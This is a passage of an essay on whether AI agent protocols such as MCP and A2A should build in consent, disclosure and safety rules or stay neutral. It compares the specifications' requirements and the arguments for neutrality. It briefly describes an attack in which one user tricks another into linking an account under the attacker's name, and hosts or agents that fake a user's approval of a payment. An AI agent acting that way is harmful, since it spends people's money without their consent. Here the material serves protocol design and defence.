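# Should interoperability standards for AI agents encode values or stay neutral?

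## Agent protocols, standards bodies and the ways a standard can carry a value

An interoperability standard is a published specification that lets software from different makers work together. Email and the web run on such standards, and since late 2024 technology companies have been writing them for AI agents, software that uses an AI model to choose and carry out actions for someone with some independence. The two most widely adopted are the Model Context Protocol (MCP), which connects AI applications to tools and data, and Agent2Agent (A2A), which lets one agent find another and give it a task. An agent using these protocols can spend its user's money or give personal details to a company the user has never heard of. A specification can require agents to ask the user first, identify themselves and follow certain safety measures, or it can define only how messages travel and leave conduct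 to software makers, contracts and law.

The choice is pressing because the protocols for carrying messages are settling. Anthropic released MCP in November 2024, and a year later developers had published more than 10,000 MCP servers, according to the Agentic AI Foundation (2025), the industry body that now houses the protocol. Google launched A2A in April 2025, and Huawei now uses it to connect its operating system's built-in assistant with apps (Agentic AI Foundation, *A2A joins AAIF's open agentic stack*, 2026). In *Mapping the Agentic AI Protocol Stack*, Edwards (2026), who heads the digital identity company cheqd, found that tool access and communication had largely converged on MCP and A2A. Edwards found no clear winner among the ways to verify an agent's identity or its delegation (the passing of limited authority from a person to an agent, or from one agent to another), which are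 the parts that would show who approved what.

Engineers at the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes many of the internet's core standards, have also begun discussing agent protocols. About 125 people attended a side meeting on the subject in Montreal, and roughly as many joined online. One of the two organisers then listed open questions in the IETF's *Agentic AI communications* (2026), including how to control permissions and privacy once an agent holds someone's credentials, and how to keep humans in the loop.

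### One booking, two protocols

Suppose a traveller asks an agent to book two nights in Vienna for at most 400 euros. The agent searches for rooms, gives the booking to a hotel group's agent, and pays. The traveller is the principal, the person or organisation an agent acts for.

The search runs over MCP. Model Context Protocol's *Architecture* (2026) divides the work between a host, clients and servers. The host is the AI application the traveller types into. It contains the clients, each of which connects to exactly one server. A server is a service that offers tools or data, here a hotel search. The client requests the server's tools and receives a list giving each tool's name, plain-language description and inputs. The AI model picks the search tool and fills in the city, the nights and the price limit. The client sends the call, and the results are returned to the model. If the server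 needs more information, such as the dates, it returns a request for input and the client repeats the call with the answer.

No step in this exchange has to wait for the traveller. Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026) describes tools as "model-controlled", meaning the model can find and invoke them based on its own reading of the request. The host is responsible for enforcing consent requirements and handling the user's authorisation decisions, so it determines whether the traveller sees anything before a call goes out. The architecture already includes one decision in the traveller's favour, which is to keep the full conversation with the host and give a server only the context it needs.

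The booking passes from one company's agent to another's over A2A. The hotel group publishes an Agent Card, a machine-readable file that describes its agent's skills, address and login requirements. The traveller's agent reads the card and sends a message asking for the room. The hotel group's agent can reply directly or open a task, which is a unit of work with its own identifier and a changing state. *A2A v1.0*, a guide for developers (Ghumare, 2026), lists the possible states. A task is first submitted, then working. It can pause because the agent needs input, such as a choice between a double bed and two singles, or because someone needs to authenticate. It ends as completed, failed, canceled or rejected. A completed booking would normally produce an artifact, in this case the confirmation.

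A2A treats the remote agent as opaque. The traveller's agent gets the card, the task identifier and the states but, as Ghumare stresses, not the remote agent's tools, memory, model or plan. That suits a hotel group that wants to keep its pricing logic private, but it also means the traveller's agent cannot see, through A2A, what happens to the traveller's passport number after it arrives.

Payment is a second MCP call, this time to a payment provider's server, with an amount and a payee. (Google Cloud and PayPal are also extending A2A with an Agent Payments Protocol, which adds a layer for authorising payments. The example keeps to the simpler case.)

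*Framework, Use Cases and Requirements for AI Agent Protocols* (Rosenberg and Jennings, 2026) distinguishes between an agent using its company's authority and one using the traveller's. In the first case, the company has a business relationship with the hotel group and logs in with its own service account. In the second, the traveller has an account with the hotel group and grants the agent access to it, typically through OAuth, a common method for giving one service limited access to an account on another without sharing the password. The hotel group may know a good deal about the traveller in the second case and almost nothing in the first.

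The 400-euro limit starts as a sentence in a conversation. It reaches the hotel group's agent only if the traveller's agent includes it in a message, which a shrewd traveller might not want. It restrains the payment tool only if someone has built that tool to accept a limit.

### The bodies that publish standards

The IETF has no membership. Anyone can join its mailing lists, and people take part as individuals, although most have employers with a stake in the outcome. Its working groups decide by "rough consensus": the chairs judge whether the group has dealt with the serious objections, and nobody counts votes. A steering group of senior engineers then approves the text, which appears in a numbered series called RFCs. Anyone can also post a draft that the IETF has not endorsed. Rosenberg and Jennings offer one such draft as groundwork for possible IETF work.

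The World Wide Web Consortium (W3C) publishes standards for the web, and its members are mostly companies, universities and public bodies. Its working groups seek consensus and vote only when that fails. A participant who cannot accept a decision can lodge a formal objection, which a council hears. A specification becomes a W3C Recommendation after the working group has shown that people can implement it and the members have reviewed it.

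MCP and A2A belong to neither body; the Agentic AI Foundation hosts both. The Linux Foundation, a nonprofit that hosts open-source projects, set it up in December 2025 around MCP and two other projects from Block and OpenAI. A2A moved there in August 2026, according to Axios' *Google-backed agentic A2A protocol gets a new home* (2026). By then the foundation had 247 member organisations, according to the Linux Foundation's *Agentic AI Foundation Welcomes 57 New Members* (2026). A governing board manages the budget and admits projects, while each project's maintainers decide what goes into its specification.

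All of these standards are voluntary. RFC 3935, the IETF's 2004 mission statement, disclaims any attempt to mandate a standard's use or to police it. A standard only defines what people must do if they claim to follow it. But if every large hotel group accepts bookings over A2A, a small maker of AI travel agents has little practical choice but to support it. Governments can also add compulsion. European rules on accessible public websites, for example, rest on a technical standard that incorporates the W3C's accessibility guidelines.

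### MUST, SHOULD and MAY

Specifications state their requirements in a fixed vocabulary, which Scott Bradner defined for the IETF in 1997 in RFC 2119. MUST marks an absolute requirement, so software that breaks it does not conform. SHOULD marks something that an implementer may skip for a valid reason, after weighing the consequences. MAY marks something optional. RFC 8174 later added that the words carry these meanings only in capitals. Both MCP and A2A use this vocabulary.

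Bradner also told authors to use the strong words sparingly, and only where software could not otherwise interoperate or where the behaviour in question could cause harm. The example of harm was a computer that resends data too often and clogs the network. The dispute over agent protocols is about questions like whether a hotel booking that the traveller never approved is harm in the same sense.

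### Consent, disclosure and safety

A value here is a view about how software should treat people, and one that software could violate while still exchanging messages correctly. For example, a payment call arrives just as reliably without the traveller's approval as with it.

Consent is a principal's agreement to something specific that an agent will do or share, given in advance and with the means to refuse. The traveller consents to paying 380 euros, non-refundable, to a named hotel. Technical authorisation is different because it can allow far more than the traveller agreed to. A token that lets the agent charge the card may work for any amount and for months.

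Disclosure means telling the other party that an AI agent is making the request, who made the agent, and for whom it acts. A scheme can disclose one of these without the others. Edwards notes that Web Bot Auth, Cloudflare's scheme and the most downloaded identity effort, addresses which agent is making a request, but not whom the agent represents or what that person authorised.

Safety covers measures that prevent or limit harm from an agent's actions, whether the cause is a mistake, an attack or misuse. In the Vienna case, these might be a check that the hotel group's agent belongs to the hotel group, a label showing that the payment tool spends money, a way to stop the booking midway, or a log kept until the dispute is over. The identity check is also an ordinary engineering requirement, and it is often hard to separate safety values from technical requirements.

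### From silence to compulsion

A standard can adopt a value with very different degrees of force. The table shows five of them for the rule that an agent should have the user's approval before it pays.

| Degree of force | What the specification contains | What conforming software may still do |
|---|---|---|
| Silence | Nothing about approval | Pay without asking |
| Advice | "Agents SHOULD ask the user before paying" | Skip the question for a reason its maker finds good |
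| Optional field | A defined place in the payment message for a record of approval | Leave the field empty, or ignore it on receipt |
| Mandatory to implement | "Payment software MUST include an approval step" | Let the user or an employer switch the step off |
| Mandatory to use | "A payment tool MUST reject a request that has no record of approval" | Accept any request that carries a record, including a false one |

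MCP's specification advises, but does not require, that a human always be able to deny a tool call, and it leaves the form of interaction to the implementer. A host could therefore make payments below 400 euros without asking the traveller and still claim to conform, if its makers had a considered reason. Because the advice concerns what appears on the traveller's screen, the payment provider's server cannot tell whether the host followed it.

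An optional field still adds information to a message. MCP's tool annotations, for example, let a server label a tool as read-only or as able to destroy data. The labels are optional, but a client MUST treat them as untrusted unless they come from a trusted server, so a strict rule can attach to an optional feature. Protocol extensions are also optional, and take effect only when both sides support them. The July 2026 revision gave MCP extensions unique names, their own maintainers and a path from experimental to official status (Model Context Protocol, 2026). A payment extension could require its adopters to get approval for every payment, even if the core protocol had no such rule.

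The difference between mandatory to implement and mandatory to use matters to, say, a company whose travel office has already approved every hotel under 400 euros. If the approval step is only mandatory to implement, the office can turn it off. If it is mandatory to use, the office cannot, and staff will have to click for every payment if the specification defines approval that way. The IETF post calls this concern prompt fatigue. A specification that accepted a standing approval ("hotels up to 400 euros, this month") would avoid much of the clicking, so a mandatory rule still leaves open what counts as approval.

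Standards bodies can also refuse to standardise a feature. If hotel groups asked for an A2A field giving the highest price a traveller would pay, for example, the maintainers might decline because the field would mostly help hotels charge more. Hotel groups could still build it privately, agent by agent, but without a shared format this would take more work and reach fewer travellers. A refusal is a decision that someone has to defend, whereas a standard may omit a feature only because nobody thought of it. The IETF defended such a refusal in 2000, when it declined to build wiretapping requirements into its standards.

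### Neutral between whom, or between what

"Neutral" has two meanings in this debate. A standard is neutral between vendors when no single vendor controls it and any vendor can implement it on equal terms. It is neutral between values when it takes no position on how agents should treat people.

Announcements about agent protocols nearly always use "neutral" in the first sense, meaning that no single company controls the protocol, and seldom distinguish it from the second. When A2A moved, the Agentic AI Foundation called itself an "open, neutral home" and said this mattered because a protocol with one owner exposes everyone else to that owner's product decisions. In the Linux Foundation's announcement of the A2A project, a Microsoft vice president welcomed it as a "neutral nonprofit project" in the same sense. Neither statement addresses whether A2A should require a traveller's approval.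 A reader could easily think otherwise and conclude that a consent rule would break a promise of neutrality, although nobody promised neutrality of that kind.

Neutrality between vendors is worth having for its own sake, and it can be hard to get. Branscombe (2026), in *The protocol proliferation problem*, points out that control over how agents find services also influences which services they find. A family hotel in Vienna would quickly be affected. But a protocol can be neutral between vendors without being neutral about values, or the reverse. A single company could own a protocol that carries any message, regardless of its contents. MCP, by contrast, has had a vendor-neutral home since December 2025, and its specification still recommends a human who can say no.

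## What MCP and A2A now say about consent, disclosure and safety

The current Model Context Protocol (MCP) specification is the revision of 28 July 2026, and its maintainers plan the next one for 30 March 2027. A2A is at version 1.0. Developers build against these released texts, so the wording shows what the maintainers are willing to ask of everyone and how firmly.

### Principles in lower case

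MCP's overview page has listed principles of consent, privacy and tool safety since the first revision (Model Context Protocol, 2024). *Specification* (Model Context Protocol, 2025), the overview for the November 2025 revision, lists four. Users must understand and explicitly consent to all data access and operations. Hosts must obtain consent before they expose a user's data to a server or pass it on. Hosts must also obtain explicit consent before they invoke any tool. The fourth principle gives users control over sampling, in which a server requests text from the host's AI model.

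If it were binding, the rule on tools would prevent the agent from paying for the Vienna booking without the traveller's agreement. But every "must" in the list is in lower case, and the page opens by adopting the convention that such words are binding only in capitals, so the principles create no requirement. The only capitalised word in the passage is in a recommendation that implementors SHOULD build robust consent flows, document the security implications and apply access controls. That sentence begins with the concession that MCP itself "cannot enforce these security principles at the protocol level".

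The working draft of MCP's July 2026 revision still contained that sentence on 14 July, two weeks before the release. The *Key Changes* list published with the release includes no edit to the sentence, so the released text very probably keeps it. The draft had dropped the principle on sampling. The release deprecates sampling, but the feature will keep working for at least a year.

Since the principles are not binding, the guidance that matters for tool calls is on the Model Context Protocol's tools page. It says that a human SHOULD be able to refuse a call, and that applications SHOULD show which tools the model can reach, signal when it uses one, and ask for confirmation. Clients SHOULD also log calls for audit and show a tool's inputs before sending them, so the traveller could notice if a passport number was about to go to a stranger. Servers MUST validate inputs, control access, limit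 the rate of calls and sanitise what they return. The page therefore requires ordinary server security but only recommends the confirmation step that would let the traveller stop a payment.

### Where MCP does require consent

MCP is stricter about elicitation, in which a server asks the user for something in the middle of a call.

The June 2025 revision (Model Context Protocol, 2025) only advised applications to make clear which server was asking, let users review their answers, and offer clear ways to decline or cancel. The November revision (Model Context Protocol, 2025) made this a MUST for clients, and the current text, Model Context Protocol's *Elicitation* (2026), keeps it. The November revision also concedes that there are things the protocol cannot enforce, so its maintainers evidently did not think servers had to be able to check a rule about the user interface before it could be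 a MUST. The maker of a host that hides the decline button can't truthfully claim to conform, even if no server can detect the violation.

Elicitation has two modes. In form mode, the server sends a list of fields and the host turns them into a form. In URL mode, the host opens a web page, and whatever the user types there bypasses both the host and its AI model. Servers MUST NOT use form mode to ask for passwords, access tokens or payment credentials, and MUST use URL mode instead. The client MUST show the full address first and MUST NOT open it without the user's explicit consent.

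The server also MUST verify that the person who opens the page is the person who started the request. This rule is meant to prevent an attack in which Alice starts a request at an honest server, receives a link for connecting an outside account, and tricks Bob, another user of the same server, into opening it. Bob consents to connecting his account for his own use, but the server stores his access tokens under Alice's name.

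These rules have gaps that matter for a hotel booking. "Sensitive information" covers only secrets that grant access or authorise transactions. A server may use a form to ask for a name or an email address at its own discretion, but a passport number doesn't clearly fit either category. Servers can also supply a default answer for any field, and clients that support defaults SHOULD pre-fill the form with them. A hotel's server could send a travel insurance field with "yes" already selected, and a host that displayed it that way would be following the specification. The traveller could still change the answer before sending.

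A host can also avoid all of these duties by not supporting elicitation, which is optional.

### How a server asks since July 2026

In earlier revisions, an MCP client and server opened a session with a handshake. A server that needed the user's answer sent its own request to the client while the original call was still running. The July 2026 revision removed both the session and the server's ability to start a request, for practical reasons. Developers wanted any copy of a busy server to be able to handle any request without shared storage (Model Context Protocol, 2026).

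A server now has to ask in its reply and wait for the client to repeat the call. Following Model Context Protocol's *Multi Round-Trip Requests* (2026), the payment for the Vienna room could go like this:

1. The client sends `tools/call` for the payment tool, with an amount of 380 euros and the hotel as payee. The request also declares that the client supports elicitation.
2. The server returns a result of type `input_required`. It contains a question for the traveller, whether to pay 380 euros with no refund, and a string called `requestState` that only the server can interpret. The first request is now over.
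3. The host shows the traveller the question and the server that is asking. The traveller can accept, decline or close the window.
4. The client sends the same `tools/call` under a new request number, with the answer `accept` and an unchanged copy of `requestState`.
5. The server checks the string, takes the payment and returns a result of type `complete`.

The server doesn't need to store anything between steps 2 and 4, because `requestState` holds what it needs. But the string passes through the client, which may be malicious. Servers therefore MUST treat it as something an attacker could have altered, and MUST protect it against tampering if it affects authorisation. They SHOULD also include in it the authenticated user, a short expiry time and a fingerprint of the original request. Without the fingerprint, a poorly written server might apply the approval for 380 euros to a second request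 for 3,800. Even with all three, the same approval could arrive twice, so a server meant to accept it only once MUST itself track whether it has been used.

According to SecurityWeek, analysts at Akamai, an internet security company, concluded that the changes "fundamentally reshape where security responsibilities reside", because server developers and platform operators now make decisions that the protocol used to enforce. The changes also let more servers ask users for confirmation. Supabase, a database company, already ran its MCP server without sessions and could not easily use elicitation. Its head of product, Inian Parameshwaran, said in Model Context Protocol's announcement that its tools could now ask users to confirm the cost of a new project, or a query that would delete data, before acting. Each server that asks for confirmation has to tie the answer to the right request.

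Under the new pattern, a server MUST NOT send an elicitation to a client that has not declared support for it. If the server cannot proceed without one, it MUST return an error naming the missing capability. A payment provider could therefore turn away every host that cannot ask its user, though no rule requires it to. The provider would still depend on the host's honesty, because a host that pressed "accept" on the traveller's behalf would send the same message as if the traveller had pressed it.

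Under a draft MCP extension for transferring files, described in November 2026, the host gets the user's approval before it sends a file. If no user is present, the agent's policy determines whether the file is sent. The draft has no reference implementation yet, and its developers expect much of the detail to change.

### Names that nobody checks

MCP has no handshake, so every request has to carry its own protocol details. Model Context Protocol's *Overview* (2026) requires each request to include the protocol version and the client's capabilities, and a server MUST reject a request that lacks either. Clients SHOULD also include their name and version, but can be configured to leave them out. Servers SHOULD name themselves in each result. They MUST also support a discovery call that returns their identity, though clients don't have to make it.

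The names are self-reported, and the protocol does not verify them. They are meant for display, logging and debugging, and implementations SHOULD NOT rely on them for security decisions. They disclose little about the caller. The hotel search server may receive the name "my-app" and version 1.0, but this field does not show whether a model or a person chose the call, who made the model, or that there is a traveller at all. A login can identify an account, but MCP's login framework is only advisory.

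These fields help engineers work out which program is misbehaving. The maintainers never presented them as a way to hold agents accountable.

### A2A's pause for authorisation

A2A has no counterpart to MCP's detailed rules for consent screens. Its main provision for consent is a task state, `TASK_STATE_AUTH_REQUIRED`, in which an agent stops work because it needs authorisation to continue.

Suppose the hotel group's agent passes the Vienna booking to an agent run by the individual hotel, which needs permission to take a 95-euro deposit. The individual hotel's agent puts its task into the authorisation-required state and waits. The hotel group's agent has no authority to approve the deposit, so it puts the task it opened for the traveller's agent into the same state. The traveller's agent has no other agent to ask, so it asks the traveller. If the traveller agrees, the authorisation goes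 back down the chain and the work resumes.

AGNTCY's *Agent Identity and Task-Based Access Control* (2026) describes the request moving up this chain until it reaches someone who can decide. It also points out that A2A 1.0 explicitly leaves the people who build the agents to define what the resulting permission covers, how long it lasts and how to revoke it (sections 7.5, 7.6.4 and 13.1). AGNTCY is an open-source project that develops identity tools for agents, so it has an interest in pointing out this gap, but it also calls the boundary deliberate.

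In practice, this gap means the traveller's "yes" might cover one deposit of 95 euros or any charge the hotel makes during the stay. It might lapse that evening or remain valid for months. A2A has a method for cancelling the task if the traveller changes plans an hour later, but using it does not necessarily withdraw the permission.

The pause also doesn't have to involve a person. MuleSoft, which sells software for connecting business systems, documents a policy that returns the authorisation-required state when a request arrives without a second access token. (Its example uses the message format from before version 1.0.) An agent that already holds a suitable token can supply it and continue without asking anyone. The token then shows only that the agent is technically authorised, and whether anyone consented depends on how the agent got it.

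Such a token may be very broad. To follow a task's updates through Google Cloud's *Package lf.a2a.v1*, a caller needs one of two OAuth scopes, which are labels that define what a token permits. One is the general scope for all of Google Cloud. Neither specifies a task, an amount or an end date.

### Why an A2A request does not name its operation

Since July, MCP calls sent over the web must give their method and tool, such as `tools/call` and `pay`, in their headers (the short labelled lines ahead of the main content). A company's gateway can use these to block payment calls without reading the rest of the request. A server can also mark a tool's inputs for copying into the headers, according to Model Context Protocol's page on tools. If the payment provider marked the amount, the gateway could refuse anything over 400 euros regardless of the model's output. Other machines along the route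 can read these headers too, so server developers SHOULD NOT mark passwords or personal data.

A gateway has much less information to act on in A2A. The operations that the Agentic AI Foundation lists for version 1.0 include `SendMessage`, `GetTask` and `CancelTask`. These manage the conversation and the task, while the request itself is inside the message, which the Foundation says is made up of text, raw bytes, a web address or structured data. A question about the price of a double room and an instruction to cancel a booking and forfeit the deposit are both sent with `SendMessage`.

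This follows from A2A's treatment of agents as opaque. The client cannot see the remote agent's tools, so it cannot name the operation it wants. It describes the result instead, and the remote agent works out which operations that requires. The Agent Card lists skills, but a skill called "manage bookings" could cover both looking up a reservation and cancelling it. The card also describes only the agent that receives the task, and A2A does not require the sending agent to publish one.

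Opacity lets companies connect their agents without exposing how they work or first agreeing on a common list of operations. It also weakens consent, because the traveller's host can ask whether to send a message to the hotel group but often cannot determine whether that message will lead to a charge. Only the remote agent can detect when it has reached a step that needs permission, so the traveller's protection depends on a pause by an agent that works for the company taking the money.

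### The provisions side by side

The table shows where the main provisions fall on the scale from silence to compulsion. All are in released text unless the last column marks them as drafts.

| Value | Protocol | Provision | Force |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consent | MCP | Explicit consent before any tool call | Lower-case "must", so not binding (November 2025 release and July 2026 draft) |
| Consent | MCP | A human who can deny tool calls, with confirmation prompts | Advice |
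| Consent | MCP | Show which server is asking; offer decline and cancel | Mandatory to use, for hosts that support elicitation |
| Consent | MCP | Explicit consent before opening a server's web page | Mandatory to use, for hosts that support URL mode |
| Consent | MCP | Return `input_required` to ask the user | Optional place to pause |
| Consent | MCP | Tie an answer to one user, one request and a short period | Advice |
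| Consent | MCP | User approval before a file transfer | Working draft of an optional extension |
| Consent | A2A | Authorisation-required state | Place to pause; scope, validity and revocation undefined |
| Disclosure | MCP | Client and server give their names | Advice; names unverified |
| Disclosure | MCP | State that an AI agent is acting, and for whom | Silence |
| Disclosure | A2A | Agent Card | Required of the agent that takes tasks, not of the one that sends them |
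| Safety | MCP | No passwords or payment credentials in forms | Mandatory to use |
| Safety | MCP | Servers validate inputs and control access | Mandatory to use |
| Safety | MCP | Distrust tool annotations from untrusted servers | Mandatory to use |
| Safety | MCP | Log tool calls for audit | Advice |
| Safety | A2A | A method for cancelling a task | Defined operation; no rule on when to use it |

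Neither MCP nor A2A is neutral, because both already contain value judgments about how agents should treat people. These mostly take the form of advice to software makers or points where an exchange can pause for a decision. The binding rules mostly concern credentials, server security and the screens on which a server asks a user questions. An agent's decision to spend someone's money is covered in MCP by a recommendation (a "SHOULD"), while A2A allows the other side's agent to pause for a decision but does not require it to.

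## The case for neutral protocols

MCP and A2A already contain value judgments, so the case for neutrality has to be that designers should aim for it, not that protocols are free of value judgments.

IETF participants disagree about whether protocols are political. Ten Oever (2019), in *Notes on networking standards and politics*, sorted their views using 39 interviews, mailing lists and meetings. Some participants hold that technology has no values of its own and becomes political only through use. Others hold that a technology's structure largely decides its uses, which makes every protocol political. Participants between these positions think that certain protocols are political under certain conditions, that any protocol can have unforeseen political effects, or that the network follows its own logic, which favours more connection. Ten Oever concludes that protocols in isolation might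 not be political, but that their design and deployment often are.

In *A paper*, a message to an Internet history mailing list, Sullivan (2021) defended Badiei and Fidler's *The Would-Be Technocracy* (2021) after disclosing a personal relationship with one of its authors. Sullivan argued that some Internet protocols may have politics built in, but that this falls far short of showing that all protocols must promote certain values. The history of several protocols fits the broader claim poorly, because their designers did not always have a clear idea of what they were doing at the time.

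Aiming at neutrality could mean including a rule about conduct only if software needs it to exchange messages, or to do so securely. Under this test, MCP's ban on asking for passwords in forms would stay, but a general duty to ask the traveller before every payment would be left out. Five arguments support this aim, and some are much better than others.

### Only the endpoints can do the whole job

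Saltzer, Reed and Clark (1984) made the oldest argument in *End-to-End Arguments in System Design*. They argued that some functions need knowledge that only the applications at either end of a connection have, and that if those applications have to perform a function anyway, a partial version inside the communication system can at most improve performance. They concluded that designers should leave such functions out of the communication system unless the gain in performance outweighs the drawbacks.

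"End-to-End Arguments in System Design" uses copying a file from one computer to another as its main example. The disk may return bad data, a program may garble the file while copying it, the network may lose a packet, or either machine may crash. A perfect network would prevent only the lost packets. The file transfer program should therefore read the finished copy back from the second disk, compare its checksum (a short number calculated from the contents) with the original's, and start again if they differ. Once the program does that, a better network only reduces the number of retries.

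One network at MIT checked every packet on each hop between gateways, so programmers assumed their files were safe. But nothing protected the data while it sat inside a gateway, and one faulty gateway swapped a pair of bytes about once in every million bytes. The errors corrupted parts of an operating system's source code, and the owners had to check their files by hand against old listings.

Approving a payment raises a similar problem. Suppose a protocol had a field recording that the traveller approved the Vienna booking. The field would still arrive intact if the host had shown 380 euros but left out "non-refundable", or if the model had taken "looks good" for a yes. It would also arrive intact if the hotel raised the price after the traveller answered, or if the agent timed out, tried again and paid twice.

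Saltzer and colleagues make the same point about delivery receipts. The ARPANET, the Internet's predecessor, sent a receipt when it delivered a message, but this was of little help to applications. They needed confirmation that the other computer had acted on the message, which only the application there could provide. Similarly, only the traveller can confirm what they agreed to, and only the payment service can confirm what it charged. A careful design would have the payment service ask the traveller to approve the final amount and terms, then charge exactly that amount.

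Putting a function in a shared layer also adds overhead for applications that don't need it, such as those of a company whose travel office approves hotels in advance.

The argument came up again in July 2026, when the IETF met in Vienna to consider forming a working group on agent protocols. The proponents wanted a session layer that would keep track of which sub-tasks belong to which job through pauses, cancellations and lost connections. According to the IETF's draft *Minutes — Agent Communication Protocols (agentproto) BoF* (2026), Mark Nottingham asked in the chat why a protocol should do this when the endpoints could manage it themselves. Richard Barnes, another participant, thought it looked like a problem for applications and noted that none of the protocols behind web pages, email or remote login can pause and resume. Nottingham was asking about context, but the same question applies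 to consent, and in both cases the burden of proof falls on whoever wants to add something to the protocol.

Ted Hardie partly answered this at the same meeting. Earlier protocols for setting up calls focused on the endpoints, but an agent's context has to move with the people involved, across devices and between organisations that may not trust each other. The proponents' example was a business traveller who says "cancel the hotel, keep the flight". Each agent can store its own notes, but the cancellation will stop at the first company unless the agents share a way to identify the job.

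A more basic reply is that MCP and A2A are languages that applications use to communicate, not the communication system in the sense of the 1984 end-to-end argument. If MCP required hosts to ask for approval before paying, that would still happen at the endpoint, and the specification would only make it compulsory. The end-to-end argument settles where approval has to take place, but not whether a standard may require it.

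Questions of trust complicate the principle of leaving functions to the endpoints. *Rethinking the Design of the Internet* (Clark and Blumenthal, 2000) warned that new demands on the network could compromise its original design principles. But their later paper, *The end-to-end argument and application design*, pointed out that the 1984 end-to-end paper had assumed two ends that were reliable and trusted each other. In its example, a person in St. Louis moves a file from San Francisco to Boston. The two computers are the ends of the transfer, but they are only agents of that person. People also receive email from senders they don't trust, and often have a relay in the middle filter out the spam because it sees more mail and can do the job better. Moors's *A critical review of "End-to-end arguments in system design"* also treats trust as an important test of where a function belongs.

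In the Vienna booking, the traveller is the person who wanted something done, and the host is software whose maker may earn more when bookings go through quickly. Leaving approval to the endpoint means leaving it to that company. The 1984 paper itself accepts that a network might encrypt all traffic to stop a misbehaving program from leaking data, even though honest programs should do their own encryption. A company gateway that blocks payments over 400 euros gives similar protection against a misbehaving agent.

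The argument still rules out treating an approval field as approval itself. A payment provider that did so would repeat the MIT programmers' mistake.

### A rule does not bind people who mean harm

*The Security Flag in the IPv4 Header* (Bellovin, 2003) was published as RFC 3514, a joke standard, on 1 April 2003. Bellovin, a researcher at AT&T, observed that firewalls have trouble telling malicious packets from merely unusual ones, and assigned the one unused bit in the header of an Internet packet to mark evil packets. Attack programs MUST set the bit to 1, while harmless packets carry a 0. Firewalls MUST drop every incoming packet that has the bit set and MUST NOT drop the others. In the section on security, Bellovin concedes that firewalls can't work properly if faulty components fail to set the bit.

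The evil bit, a flag that senders would set on their own malicious packets, would be easy to implement. It fails because only the senders know the right value, and malicious senders have every reason to lie. The general argument is that a specification can't enforce its own safety rules, and the people those rules are meant to stop will ignore them. The rules then burden honest developers without stopping fraudsters.

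The instruction to let unmarked packets through adds a second problem, because a firewall that followed it would be worse than one that ignored the bit. A payment provider could end up worse off in the same way if it skipped its own fraud checks whenever a request was marked as approved by the user.

But most hosts that would skip a confirmation step don't belong to fraudsters. Their makers may have found that prompts reduce sales, or may never have thought about adding them. Many of these makers want to conform because customers and business partners expect it, so a MUST in the standard can change what they build. The argument also fails wherever the recipient can verify a request. A provider that accepts only requests with a valid digital signature doesn't depend on the sender's honesty, because a sender without the right key can't produce one.

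The evil bit is a good objection to self-declaration, and some of what agents exchange is self-declared. MCP's specification already warns against relying on client names for security. User approval is harder to verify, because a host can press "accept" itself. A signature would prove which host sent the answer, but a dishonest host could sign a false one. At the Vienna meeting, Altanai Bisht objected to a draft charter that put the behavioural security of agents entirely out of scope. Bisht did not expect the protocol to prevent deepfakes, but wanted it to carry audit signals that would help applications detect misuse.

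### Rights depend on law and politics

In *Requiem for a Dream*, Mueller and Badiei (2019) challenge the idea that engineers can secure human rights through Internet standards. They call such rights "primarily a political and institutional accomplishment" and argue that talk of governing through architecture oversimplifies how technology and society affect each other.

For agents, the argument would start from the premise that a right is worth little unless an institution will enforce it. A standards body can't fine anyone, order a refund or make a company adopt its specification. If the hotel takes 380 euros that the traveller never agreed to pay, the traveller gets the money back through consumer law, the card company's rules or a court. A MUST in MCP doesn't directly strengthen any of these, and it may do harm if legislators come to think that engineers have dealt with the problem.

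Cath's *The Technology We Choose to Create* studies the campaign that Mueller and Badiei criticise, drawing on 65 interviews and two years of ethnography at the IETF. Advocates spent three years writing human rights guidance for protocol designers, published in 2017 as RFC 8280, but few designers used it. Mueller and Badiei attribute this to the advocates' simplified view of technology. Cath, who helped write the guidance, attributes much of it to the engineers' belief that they should not prescribe how people use their work. Several told Cath that the IETF has no protocol police. Cath treats that belief as a choice and denies that rights and standards are technically incompatible.

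These explanations can both be true, and neither makes the campaign look effective. But a protection could still be useful once a protocol contained it, even though the campaign failed to persuade designers. If law is the main protection, people need evidence to use it. A traveller who disputes a charge has a stronger case with a reliable record of what the host displayed and what the traveller answered, and a court can't order software to produce a record it never made. Law is also slow and expensive for small sums. Few people would sue a hotel abroad over an unwanted 95-euro deposit, so a prompt before the charge may help them more than a right to recover the money.

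Mueller and Badiei's argument is convincing against anyone who wants a consent rule instead of liability, but someone who wants both can accept nearly all of it.

### People and states disagree about values

If a global standard encodes one answer to a disputed question, everyone who uses it has to accept that answer. For example, a government may want every agent to name the person it acts for, while a patient booking a clinic appointment may have good reasons not to be named. Since standards are voluntary, those who disagree can write their own. Agents that follow different standards might then be unable to work together, which would defeat the purpose of having a standard.

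Agreement on a general principle may not help much. RFC 8492, which describes a method for secure password login, is one of the few specifications to include the human rights section that the advocates wanted, but its contents were certainly not what they had meant. Cath recounts that the section gave the right to keep and bear arms as an example of the right to protect oneself, and presented the protocol as a weapon against "criminals, governments, lawyers, etc."

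Agent protocols already involve companies that answer to different governments. Staff from Nokia, Cisco, Huawei, China Mobile and Alibaba presented the Vienna proposals, and Grace Rachmany, a participant, noted the growing influence of Chinese and Southeast Asian developers. Rival standards have also emerged before, in encryption, when another standards body published a variant of the IETF's TLS 1.3 that let organisations keep inspecting traffic.

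Silence carries a similar risk, however. *On the Politics of Standards* (ten Oever, Sullivan and Andersdotter, 2017) warned that if the IETF took no explicit position on the political effects of its work, other bodies might decide for it, or gain importance at its expense because they did consider such questions. Similarly, if A2A has no field for agents to identify themselves, a government that wants them to do so may write a national format, and its neighbours may write their own.

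This argument is stronger against some rules than others. Hardly anyone would start a rival protocol to escape a ban on collecting passwords through forms. A requirement to disclose whom an agent represents would be far more divisive, so designers have more reason to leave it out or let each jurisdiction decide. Clark and three colleagues developed the latter approach in a 2002 paper on "tussle".

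### Early rules outlast the reasons for them

Nobody has much experience yet supervising agents that spend money, so designers who write detailed rules now will probably get some of them wrong. Those mistakes will be hard to remove once thousands of servers depend on them. Saltzer and colleagues observed in 1984 that designers often specify a communication system before they know what applications will use it, and are tempted to "help" by adding more functions than users need.

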